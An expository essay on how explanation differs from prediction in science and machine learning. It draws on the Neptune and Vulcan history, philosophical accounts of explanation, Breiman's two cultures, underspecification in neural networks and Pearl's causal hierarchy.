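# Prediction and mechanistic understanding in machine learning: what it takes to explain, extrapolate and intervene

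## What does an explanation give that a prediction does not?

Machine learning makes models by adjusting their numbers, called parameters, until their outputs match recorded data. Such a model can predict very well even when nobody, including its makers, knows why its predictions are right, whether they would still be right under conditions absent from the data, or what would happen if someone changed the system. Scientists have usually looked to theories and mechanisms for that knowledge. Philosophers of science have long asked how much it adds to good prediction, and the question now has practical importance because of neural networks, the large models behind today's AI systems. It applies both to a network, which is a model of its data, and to the model of the network that people need in order to interpret, steer or retrain it.

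### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomy has a case that looks at first like a clean comparison between a rule that merely fits and a theory that explains. In 1766 Johann Titius, a German professor, slipped a numerical pattern into a book he was translating, and a few years later the astronomer Johann Bode made it popular. In its modern form the Titius-Bode rule gives a planet's mean distance from the Sun, in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's own mean distance), as

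$$d = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on outward. Mercury needs n = −∞, which makes the second term vanish. One ordinary step down from Venus, to n = −1, would put it at 0.55 AU.

| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
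| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

When Titius and Bode proposed their rule, the six known planets, Mercury to Saturn, left a gap at n = 3. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, whose distance was within 2 percent of what the rule predicted. Ceres, discovered in 1801 and at first counted as a planet, filled the gap. Krajnović (2020) recounts in *John Couch Adams* how these two fits turned the rule from a curiosity into a "law". Neptune, discovered in 1846, did not fit it.

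The rule is a *fitted model*, which means that someone adjusted its parameters to match observed data, and its parts need not correspond to anything in the system. Its 0.4, 0.3 and 2 match a list of distances, but none of them stands for a mass or a force, and astronomers still have no accepted derivation of the rule from deeper principles. In machine learning, the range and frequency of cases from which a model's training data come is the *training distribution*, and prediction for cases outside it is *extrapolation*, or out-of-distribution prediction. The rule's original data ran from 0.39 to 9.58 AU, so Ceres fell inside the range and Uranus and Neptune outside. An astronomer in 1801 had a formula with two striking confirmations, one of them an extrapolation to twice the largest distance in the data, but could not tell from the fit alone that the formula would miss the next planet by almost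 9 AU.

Newton's theory of gravity is a *theoretical model*, meaning that it derives what a system does from stated parts, laws or principles, and so has consequences for cases nobody has checked. Its parts are bodies with masses, positions and velocities. Its law is that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Every planet therefore disturbs the motion of every other, and an astronomer can calculate by how much.

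Astronomers found 17 sightings of Uranus from before its discovery in 1781, by observers who had mistaken it for a star. No single orbit fitted both these and the later observations, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the proposed explanations: bad old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, a massive moon, a law of gravity that changes at great distances, and an unseen planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier rejected all but the last. He then reversed the usual calculation, working from the irregularities in Uranus's motion to the mass and orbit of a body that would produce them.

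Le Verrier took his initial distance for the unknown planet from the Titius-Bode rule. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes the memoir of June 1846 in which Le Verrier asked whether a planet at twice the distance of Uranus could account for the irregularities in Uranus's motion. By the end of August he had refined this to a mean distance of 36.154 AU, which he said had to lie between 35.04 and 37.90, and a mass of 1/9300 of the Sun's. Johann Galle in Berlin received the predicted position on 23 September and found Neptune that night, 52 arcminutes (less than one degree) from it.

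Most of the predicted orbit was wrong. The true mean distance is well outside Le Verrier's limits, and the true mass is about half of his. John Couch Adams, who worked on the problem independently in Cambridge, also put the planet much too far out, at about 37 AU. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident", and the errors in the orbit gave him some reason to. But a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in. The disturbance depends mostly on the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance, and *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) notes that the calculations recovered this ratio much better than they recovered the mass. Le Verrier's mass was about 2.1 times the true value, while his ratio was about 1.4 times the true value. His orbit also ran fairly close to the real one during the decades that his observations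 covered. The theory and the data together determined the planet's direction well but its distance poorly, and he had relied on the rule for the distance. The rule has no term for direction, and François Arago, director of the Paris Observatory, told the French Academy that October that it could never have shown in which direction to look, or that there was a planet to find.

Le Verrier then tried the same kind of inference on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves around the Sun by 5,599.7 arcseconds per century as seen from the Earth. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes 5,025.6 of these to the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and about 531.5 to the pull of the other planets, which leaves about 43 with no Newtonian source. Le Verrier proposed another unseen body, this time inside Mercury's orbit, which he named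 Vulcan. He announced its discovery in 1860, based on a country doctor's report of a black dot crossing the Sun. More sightings followed, and eclipse expeditions were still looking for Vulcan in 1908, but according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), no credible evidence ever appeared.

Others tried adjusting the law. Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 in place of Newton's 2 would produce Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, but Berche and Medina point out that the same exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity gave 43 arcseconds with no number adjusted for the purpose. Le Verrier had written in 1846 that changing the law of gravitation should be the last resort. That was good advice for Uranus, but explaining Mercury's orbit did require a new law.

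A theoretical model extrapolates further than a fitted rule, but it can still be wrong where nobody has tested it. A model can also combine theory with fitting. Le Verrier fitted the mass and orbit of the planet he predicted to data, using Newton's equations, which he did not fit. Newton's theory gave him separate assumptions about bodies and forces, so when astronomers failed to find Vulcan, they knew which assumptions to suspect.

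Those commitments describe a *mechanism*, that is, the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation, which together produce the behaviour to be explained. They also bear on what would happen under an *intervention*, a change imposed on one part of a system from outside rather than merely observed. Nobody can remove Jupiter, but a Newtonian can calculate how Saturn would move without it. The Titius-Bode rule assigns each planet a distance according to its rank. It does not determine whether Saturn, without Jupiter, would keep its rank and stay where it is or take Jupiter's rank and belong at 5.2 AU.

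### Hempel: explanation as prediction after the fact

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation was Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model (*nomos* is Greek for law), which left little room for a difference between explanation and prediction. The model has structured the debate about explanation since Hempel proposed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. In this model, an explanation is a valid deductive argument whose conclusion is the fact to be explained. The premises must be true and include at least one law of nature and, for a particular event, the conditions at the time. For example, we explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by deducing them from Newton's laws and the masses and motions of the Sun and planets.

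Hempel concluded that explanations and predictions have the same form and differ only in whether the reasoner has already observed the event when drawing the conclusion. His thesis has two parts, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The example of a flagpole's shadow poses a problem for the second half. A pole 15 feet high casts a shadow 20 feet long when the Sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. From the height, the angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow, and the deduction explains it. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, the angle and the same law. This is a sound way to measure the pole, but it doesn't explain the height, since the shadow is not the reason the pole is 15 feet high.

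A barometer raises the same problem without any geometry. A sharp fall in the reading is a good sign of a storm, and if storms always followed such falls, we could deduce the storm from the reading. But the reading would not explain the storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. The reading is still enough for someone who only wants to know whether to take in the washing, and much of what people want from machine learning is prediction of this kind.

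By 1965, Hempel himself defended only the first half with much confidence. The philosopher Michael Scriven had attacked that half too, using the example of paresis. This late form of syphilis develops only in people whose syphilis is untreated, and only in a minority of them. Untreated syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis, yet no doctor could have predicted that the patient would develop it. Hempel replied that such an explanation is incomplete until someone finds out how the minority who develop paresis differ from the rest.

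Hempel's model also leaves unclear what counts as a law. Hempel could refuse to count the Titius-Bode rule as an explanation because it is not a law, but he then needed a way to tell laws from regularities that merely happen to hold. A natural test is whether the regularity supports counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had things been otherwise. He accepted that laws pass this test, but he thought counterfactuals too obscure to provide an independent criterion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* record.

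### Woodward: what if things had been different?

James Woodward starts from the counterfactuals that Hempel distrusted. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, takes a textbook derivation of the electric field around a long straight wire. Divide the wire into short segments, treat each as a point charge, apply Coulomb's law to each and add up the contributions. The result is

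$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. This meets Hempel's conditions. What makes it explanatory, for Woodward, is something those conditions leave out: the same materials also show how the field would change if things were different. Double the charge and the field doubles. Replace the wire with a charged sphere, and the same method gives a field that falls off with the square of the distance. Swap copper for iron and nothing changes, so the metal is irrelevant. An explanation, on this view, is whatever lets people answer a range of such what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

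In one sense, the storm would not have come if the barometer reading had not fallen, because a steady reading would have meant steady pressure. To exclude such cases, Woodward considers only what would happen under an intervention. An intervention on X to test whether X affects Y must be the sole source of the change in X, must affect Y only through X, if at all, and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. Turning a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions, and it does not affect whether a storm comes. A natural process with the right causal history would also count as an intervention. Woodward admits that his definition uses causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to something simpler. He denies that it is viciously circular, because one has to know about the other causes of Y but not yet whether X is a cause of Y. Other researchers, including the computer scientist Judea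 Pearl, were already building a formal calculus around a similar idea, and Woodward cites their definitions alongside his own.

A relation that explains must then have *invariance*, which means that it continues to hold when conditions change or when someone alters other parts of the system. In particular, it must hold under some interventions on the quantities it relates. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true and stay true when the weather changes, but adding a penny makes it false, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. Invariance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), which Woodward co-wrote, gives the example of a spring that obeys Hooke's law until someone stretches it too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of changes, but it also fails where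 relativistic effects become important.

Two consequences matter for machine learning. First, explanation does not require laws of nature. An equation that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser is not a law, but it can explain the height if its coefficients stay the same when a gardener changes the dose. If they change, the equation only summarises how the plants happened to grow. Second, Woodward warns that invariance differs from breadth. A generalisation may correctly describe many different systems and still fail under intervention, so a long record of accurate predictions on varied cases is evidence of breadth but does not establish invariance.

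### The mechanists: parts, activities, organisation

Philosophers of biology objected to Hempel for a different reason. Biology has few laws, yet biologists still explain things, usually by breaking a system into its parts. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. On their account, explaining the change means describing the steps in between. For a nerve impulse, this means describing the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

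This is a stronger requirement than Woodward's. A randomised trial that shows that a drug causes recovery supports a relation that holds under intervention, which Woodward would count as at least a shallow explanation. The mechanists would still want to know how the drug works, though they disagree about how much detail is enough. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them, so Craver classes their model as a mechanism sketch.

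Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Their best example comes from physics. Magnets and fluids have almost nothing in common at the molecular level, but they behave alike near their critical points (for a magnet, the temperature at which it loses its magnetism). Physicists explain the similarity by showing that most molecular details make no difference to it. Michael Strevens bases a theory of explanation on this idea. It starts with all the causal influences on an event and removes whatever is not needed to bring it about. An explanation of why a window broke can omit nearly everything about the rock except that it was heavy and fast. The dispute matters for neural networks because the complete list of their parts is available from the start but is, by itself, nearly useless to a human reader.

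Philosophers also disagree about what it means to "produce" a change. Craver borrows Woodward's account of causation. Stuart Glennan instead explains causation in terms of mechanisms, so that one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them. In their joint paper, Machamer, Darden and Craver declined to give a general theory and pointed to particular activities such as pushing and attracting. Attraction is on their list, so Newtonian gravity counts as part of a mechanism by that standard, even though Newton gives no steps between the Sun's mass and a planet's motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that general theories of causation now flourish in computer science and statistics, which makes the refusal look premature.

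### De Regt: seeing the consequences

On all of these accounts, something can be an explanation even if nobody understands it. Hempel regarded the feeling of understanding as a matter for psychology. Woodward and the mechanists look for relations and parts in the world, which could be far too complicated for a person to grasp. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, by contrast, argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. His test of intelligibility, set out in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) and developed from earlier work with Dennis Dieks, is whether they can recognise characteristic consequences of the theory qualitatively, without exact calculations.

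The standard illustration is a gas in a closed container. Anyone who pictures the gas as a swarm of moving molecules can see, without solving an equation, that heating makes them move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. Le Verrier could reason about gravity in the same way. His surviving manuscripts on Neptune run to about 1,300 pages, but according to Laskar he needed only simple considerations to see that the planet disturbing Uranus must lie well beyond it.

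Because the test depends on the skills of the people who apply it, a theory can be intelligible to one generation and opaque to another. Some philosophers find that too subjective for an account of science. But De Regt's view captures something the others miss. Suppose someone answers questions about a neural network by running an exact copy of it. The copy gives the right answer to every what-if question, including questions about changes to the network's parts, because one can make the same changes to the copy and see what happens. It also contains every detail a mechanist could ask for. Yet its owner may be unable to predict any of the answers without running it. Whether this person lacks an explanation, or has one but lacks understanding, depends on which account one accepts.

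### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function made of many simple steps. The input, coded as a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list *a* by a grid of parameters *W*, adds further parameters *b*, and applies a simple nonlinear function *f*, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$a' = f(Wa + b)$$

The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They differ from input to input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

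Training begins with random parameters. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter *w*, and the training program moves every parameter a small step downhill,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. Then it repeats this with new examples, often millions of times. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nothing in the procedure requires any part of the network to correspond to anything in the world. A trained network is thus a fitted model in the sense of the Titius-Bode rule, with billions of parameters where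 the rule has three.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token, and each layer adds something to these lists. Its distinctive part is the *attention head*, which moves information from one token's position to another's. The head computes a short list of numbers, the query, for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that token and each earlier one. It computes all three by multiplying the token's activations by trained parameters. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the corresponding value, and the head adds the weighted average of the values at the current position. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the information that the subject is plural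 from "keys" to the position where the model predicts the verb. Attention layers alternate with ordinary layers, which treat each position separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 attention layers, and 175 billion parameters.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller, chosen dataset. It uses the same update rule but starts from the trained parameters instead of random ones. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or to make a model refuse certain requests.

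A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity off a network's activations. To test for the tense of a sentence, for example, a researcher records the network's activations on a few thousand sentences of known tense, fits a weighted sum of those activations to the labels, and checks the result on sentences left out of the fitting. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about tense. The network may not use that information, just as a barometer reading carries information about the weather without affecting it. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Anyone who has the parameters can alter any part of the network and run it again, which Le Verrier could not do with the solar system.

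## Can the model that predicts best be the wrong model?

Machine learning researchers usually judge a network by its error on test data, which are examples kept out of training. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman urged other statisticians to judge their models the same way. In comments published with his essay in *Statistical Science*, David Cox and Brad Efron doubted that accurate prediction was enough for science.

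### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs x, such as a patient's blood tests, into an output y, such as whether the patient survives. Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture assume an equation for the inside of the box, fit its parameters, and draw conclusions about nature from the fitted values. Those in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well from x, such as a decision tree or neural network. He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture.

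Most of the equations they assumed were standard forms, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, rather than theoretical models like Newton's. Breiman complained that people read the weights as facts about nature. He recalled a study of faculty salaries at a university, which used gender and measures of academic performance as inputs. People accepted its statistically significant weight for gender as strong evidence of discrimination, with little thought about whether a weighted sum described salaries. The usual tests of fit were little help in detecting a wrong equation. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a known amount of nonlinearity, the tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

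Breiman thought test data provided a better check, and one of his examples was a set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Guessing that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, was wrong 17.4 percent of the time. Breiman's random forest, which takes the majority prediction of many decision trees, was wrong 12.3 percent of the time. The two methods also ranked different measurements as most important. The regression ranked numbers 7 and 11 highest, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The forest ranked numbers 12 and 17 highest, and a forest with either one alone was wrong only 14.3 percent of the time. Breiman concluded that better predictors also give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data, so statisticians should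 get the accuracy first and look for the reasons afterwards.

Cox accepted, somewhat against his instincts, that a black box may be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where new cases closely resemble old ones. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions, he wrote. His examples were the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in Britain, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10 percent. Breiman agreed that in such cases, where the data don't bear directly on the question, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data and scientific knowledge. The two still disagreed about how common these cases are.

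Efron objected that accurate prediction is not always enough. A post office only needs a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. Breiman replied that the more accurate a model is, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important.

Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, sided with Cox and Efron. Testing a model on held-out data assumes that new cases are statistically equivalent to the test cases. Kass found this assumption appropriate in many business and technological settings but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings". The usual test score measures performance within the training distribution, and Cox's examples lie outside it. Breiman's reply to Efron has a separate weakness, which appears even when conditions stay the same.

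### How a false model can predict better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from a standard formula for the expected squared error when a fitted model f̂ predicts a new observation Y from an input x:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

Var(Y) is noise, which would remain even if the analyst knew the true equation. Bias is the error that comes from assuming the wrong form of equation. The last term is the variance from estimating parameters on a limited sample, since another sample would give somewhat different estimates. An analyst who wants to explain y tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict y tries only to minimize the total and may accept some bias if doing so reduces the variance by more.

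Suppose that nature produces y from two inputs:

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \varepsilon$$

The noise ε and both inputs each have variance 1. The correlation between the inputs is 0.9, and b₂ is 0.2. An analyst with 50 observations can either fit the true form, which includes both inputs, or drop x₂.

Dropping x₂ adds little bias, because x₁ explains all but 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance in x₂. The squared bias therefore averages 0.2² × 0.19 = 0.0076. Each estimated coefficient adds 1/50 = 0.02 to the average variance of the predictions, so dropping one reduces that variance by the same amount. The expected errors for new observations at the same input values are as follows.

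| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True form (x₁ and x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| False form (x₁ only) | 1 | 0.0076 | 0.02 | 1.0276 |

With noise variance σ², n observations and correlation ρ, the false form predicts better on average whenever

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} > b_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Shmueli gives a version for any number of omitted inputs. Leaving inputs out tends to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the inputs are highly correlated and there are few observations. In this example, the true form starts to predict better at 132 observations.

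With only 50 cases, the false form is the better choice for predicting new cases of the same kind. But it gives x₂ no effect, although raising x₂ by one unit would raise y by 0.2. It also overstates the effect of x₁ with x₂ held fixed, by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average, because it attributes most of x₂'s effect to x₁. An analyst who followed Breiman's advice and trusted the variables in the more accurate model would dismiss x₂.

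The true form doesn't estimate the effects well from 50 observations either. Its estimate of b₂ has a standard error of about 0.32 and would be negative in roughly a quarter of samples. Even for b₁, its typical error is 0.32, compared with 0.23 for the false form, including bias. However, the true form's errors centre on zero and shrink as data accumulate, while the false form's estimate of b₁ settles 0.18 too high. At 50 observations, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for b₁ from the false form would miss the true value about one time in four.

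Shmueli also describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers assume that a model predicts well because it supports their causal theory. She and a colleague found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims in two leading information systems journals, but only seven had properly built or tested a predictive model. A good explanation may also use information that isn't available when a forecast is made. For example, the barrel helps explain a wine's quality, but a forecaster can't use it while the grapes are still on the vine. Shmueli therefore treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities and wants researchers to report both.

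### Many models that fit equally well

The bias-variance tradeoff matters less as datasets grow, because the variance shrinks. But even with unlimited data, the true form in the example would have an error only 0.0076 lower than the false one, a difference of less than 1 percent of the total error. With many candidate models, a lot of them can fall within a margin that small.

Many different models often predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. Suppose an analyst wants the best regression that uses five of 30 possible inputs. There are about 140,000 combinations, and many of them usually have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. One might use inputs 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and another 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, so the analyst could draw different conclusions about which inputs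 matter depending on the model chosen. Breiman found the same effect in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random initial parameters, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Breiman used the Rashomon effect, in which different models predict about equally well, to criticise data modeling, but it also limits what anyone can learn from his random forests. In the hepatitis data, measurements 12 and 17 were so highly correlated that either could replace the other. The forest's accuracy was good evidence that they carried information about survival, but it could not show which of them, if either, had anything to do with why patients died. Breiman suggested averaging many competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate but doesn't determine which model is right.

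Later researchers found an advantage in this abundance. Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, note that noisy data tend to produce many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that some of these are often simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that a large enough set of good models contains whole neighbourhoods of similar functions, and a simple function can often approximate those in a given neighbourhood. This corrects Breiman's view that accuracy generally requires complexity. Having many good models therefore makes it easier to find one that people can read, but a readable model can still be false, as the regression without x₂ was.

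Equally accurate models can also disagree in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes how many models are near-optimal, how often they disagree about individual cases, and whether they base their predictions on the same input features. Even two models that agree on the cases and the features may compute their answers differently.

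### Underspecification

The best-known study of this problem in large networks is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, 2020). D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They suspected that such models would behave differently outside that distribution.

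In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator and so determines things like the initial parameters. On ordinary ImageNet test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often the copies disagreed on individual images. Two of them typically disagreed on about 16 percent of the ImageNet images and about 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The copies' ordinary test scores were too similar to be much help in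 choosing among them.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that theoretical models can have the same problem. In a simple epidemic model, people go from susceptible to infected to recovered, and early growth depends on the difference between the infection rate and the recovery rate. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not the two rates, so versions of the model that fit the counts equally well can predict very different peaks. If cases grow by about 10 percent a day, an infection that lasts one day on average will peak with about 0.4 percent of the population infected at once, while one that lasts 20 days will peak at about 30 percent. Le Verrier similarly could not separate Neptune's mass from its distance well. In the epidemic model, doctors can resolve the uncertainty by measuring how long the illness lasts in patients. The parameters of a ResNet have no such meaning,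 so the practical way to choose among the 50 copies is to test them on the kind of images they will be used on.

Later work clarified when seeds matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that much of the variation between runs in ordinary test scores is due to chance, because the set of test images is finite. Without this effect, the standard deviation between standard ImageNet runs was only about 0.03 points. This sharpens the underspecification problem, because the runs are even harder to tell apart within the training distribution than they seem. The study still found real variation between runs under distribution shift, and in one unstable case of fine-tuning a language model.

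Variation between runs is not always much larger on shifted data than on familiar data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from real changes in conditions, reported an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, leaving aside two datasets with small test groups. The figures may have been so close because the training data came from several sources and researchers could use some shifted data to choose between models. Many studies have also found that models that score better on familiar data tend to do better on shifted data. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases of the reverse on five of the six datasets it examined, so the best predictor on familiar data can be a poor choice elsewhere.

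In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of recordings, using different random seeds. Every run began from the same parameters, so the seed mainly affected the order of the examples. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by as much as 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice. The seed also changed how much worse the model did for some groups of speakers than for others. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on these gaps but did not remove it. Making three passes through the original 460 hours instead of one did not reduce it.

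## Why does a perfect fit to observations leave the effect of an intervention open?

Two models can match the observations exactly, even with unlimited data, and still give different predictions of what would happen if someone changed the system. Enough observations can show an analyst that a regression has left out an input, but they can't show which of these two models is right about the change.

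### Two machines with the same data

Suppose two machines each have two lights, X and Y, and each light is either on (1) or off (0) in every round. In the copying machine, a fair coin flip determines whether X is on. Y then copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite. In the hidden-coin machine, X shows the result of a fair coin flip inside the case, and Y copies that result, rather than X, with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite.

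The two machines look the same from outside. In each, both lights are on in 40 percent of rounds, both are off in 40 percent, only X is on in 10 percent, and only Y is on in 10 percent. When X is on, Y is on 80 percent of the time. Watching for longer gives better estimates of these percentages but cannot distinguish the machines, because the percentages are the same for both.

Suppose someone opens the case and forces X on. In the copying machine, Y still copies X, so Y is on 80 percent of the time. In the hidden-coin machine, Y follows a coin that doesn't respond to X, so Y is on only 50 percent of the time. A neural network trained on records of either machine would learn to predict a 0.8 probability that Y is on when X is on, and no other prediction would have a lower loss. That prediction is right for both machines when X is only observed to be on, but it is right only for the copying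 machine when X is forced on.

*Structural causal models*, which Judea Pearl developed, make the difference explicit. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four things: background variables U, which come from outside the model; a probability distribution over them; the variables of interest V; and, for each of these, a function that computes its value from its direct causes,

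$$V_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

where pa stands for "parents", the direct causes within the model. The arrow replaces an equals sign because the function works in only one direction. Let U₁ be a fair coin, let U₂ be 1 with probability 0.2, and let ⊕ mean "flip the value if U₂ is 1". The two machines are then

$$\text{Copying:}\quad X \leftarrow U_1,\quad Y \leftarrow X \oplus U_2$$

$$\text{Hidden coin:}\quad X \leftarrow U_1,\quad Y \leftarrow U_1 \oplus U_2$$

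An intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. This operation is a formal counterpart of Woodward's idea of an intervention. Under do(X = 1), Y becomes 1 ⊕ U₂ in the copying machine, where it is on with probability 0.8, but stays U₁ ⊕ U₂ in the hidden-coin machine, where it is on with probability 0.5.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

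*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what one variable indicates about another, P(y | x). Intervention concerns what would happen if an action were taken, P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold.

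Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and rarely to others. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all non-resistant patients die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of non-resistant patients survive.

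| Question | With drug | Without drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the hospital's records | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone, or no one, took it | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to people it helps. Giving it to everyone would do great harm. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 89 percent would have died if a doctor had given them the drug. This is a counterfactual claim, and no experiment can check it directly because nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently.

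The copying machine shows why even perfect experiments leave such questions open. Suppose both lights are on, and we ask whether Y would have been off if X had been off. With the functions above, Y would certainly have been off, because U₂ did not flip the value. Now suppose instead that Y copies X with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows a separate fair coin. Y is still on 80 percent of the time when someone forces X on and 20 percent when someone forces it off, so every experiment on X gives the same result as before. But in a quarter of the rounds with both lights on, Y would have been on even if X had been off.

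### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the machines are typical. In their terms, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one, for a given system, if every structural causal model that matches the system on the lower level also matches it on the higher one. If intervention collapsed to association, perfect observational data would be enough to work out the effect of every action. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that, for almost all systems, no higher level collapses to a lower one.

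"Almost all" here means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution, the probability that it has a collapse is zero. Exceptions do exist. For example, if a fair coin sets X and Y always equals X, observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual. The gap between association and intervention has no exceptions, because for any system there is another with the same observational data but different effects of intervention.

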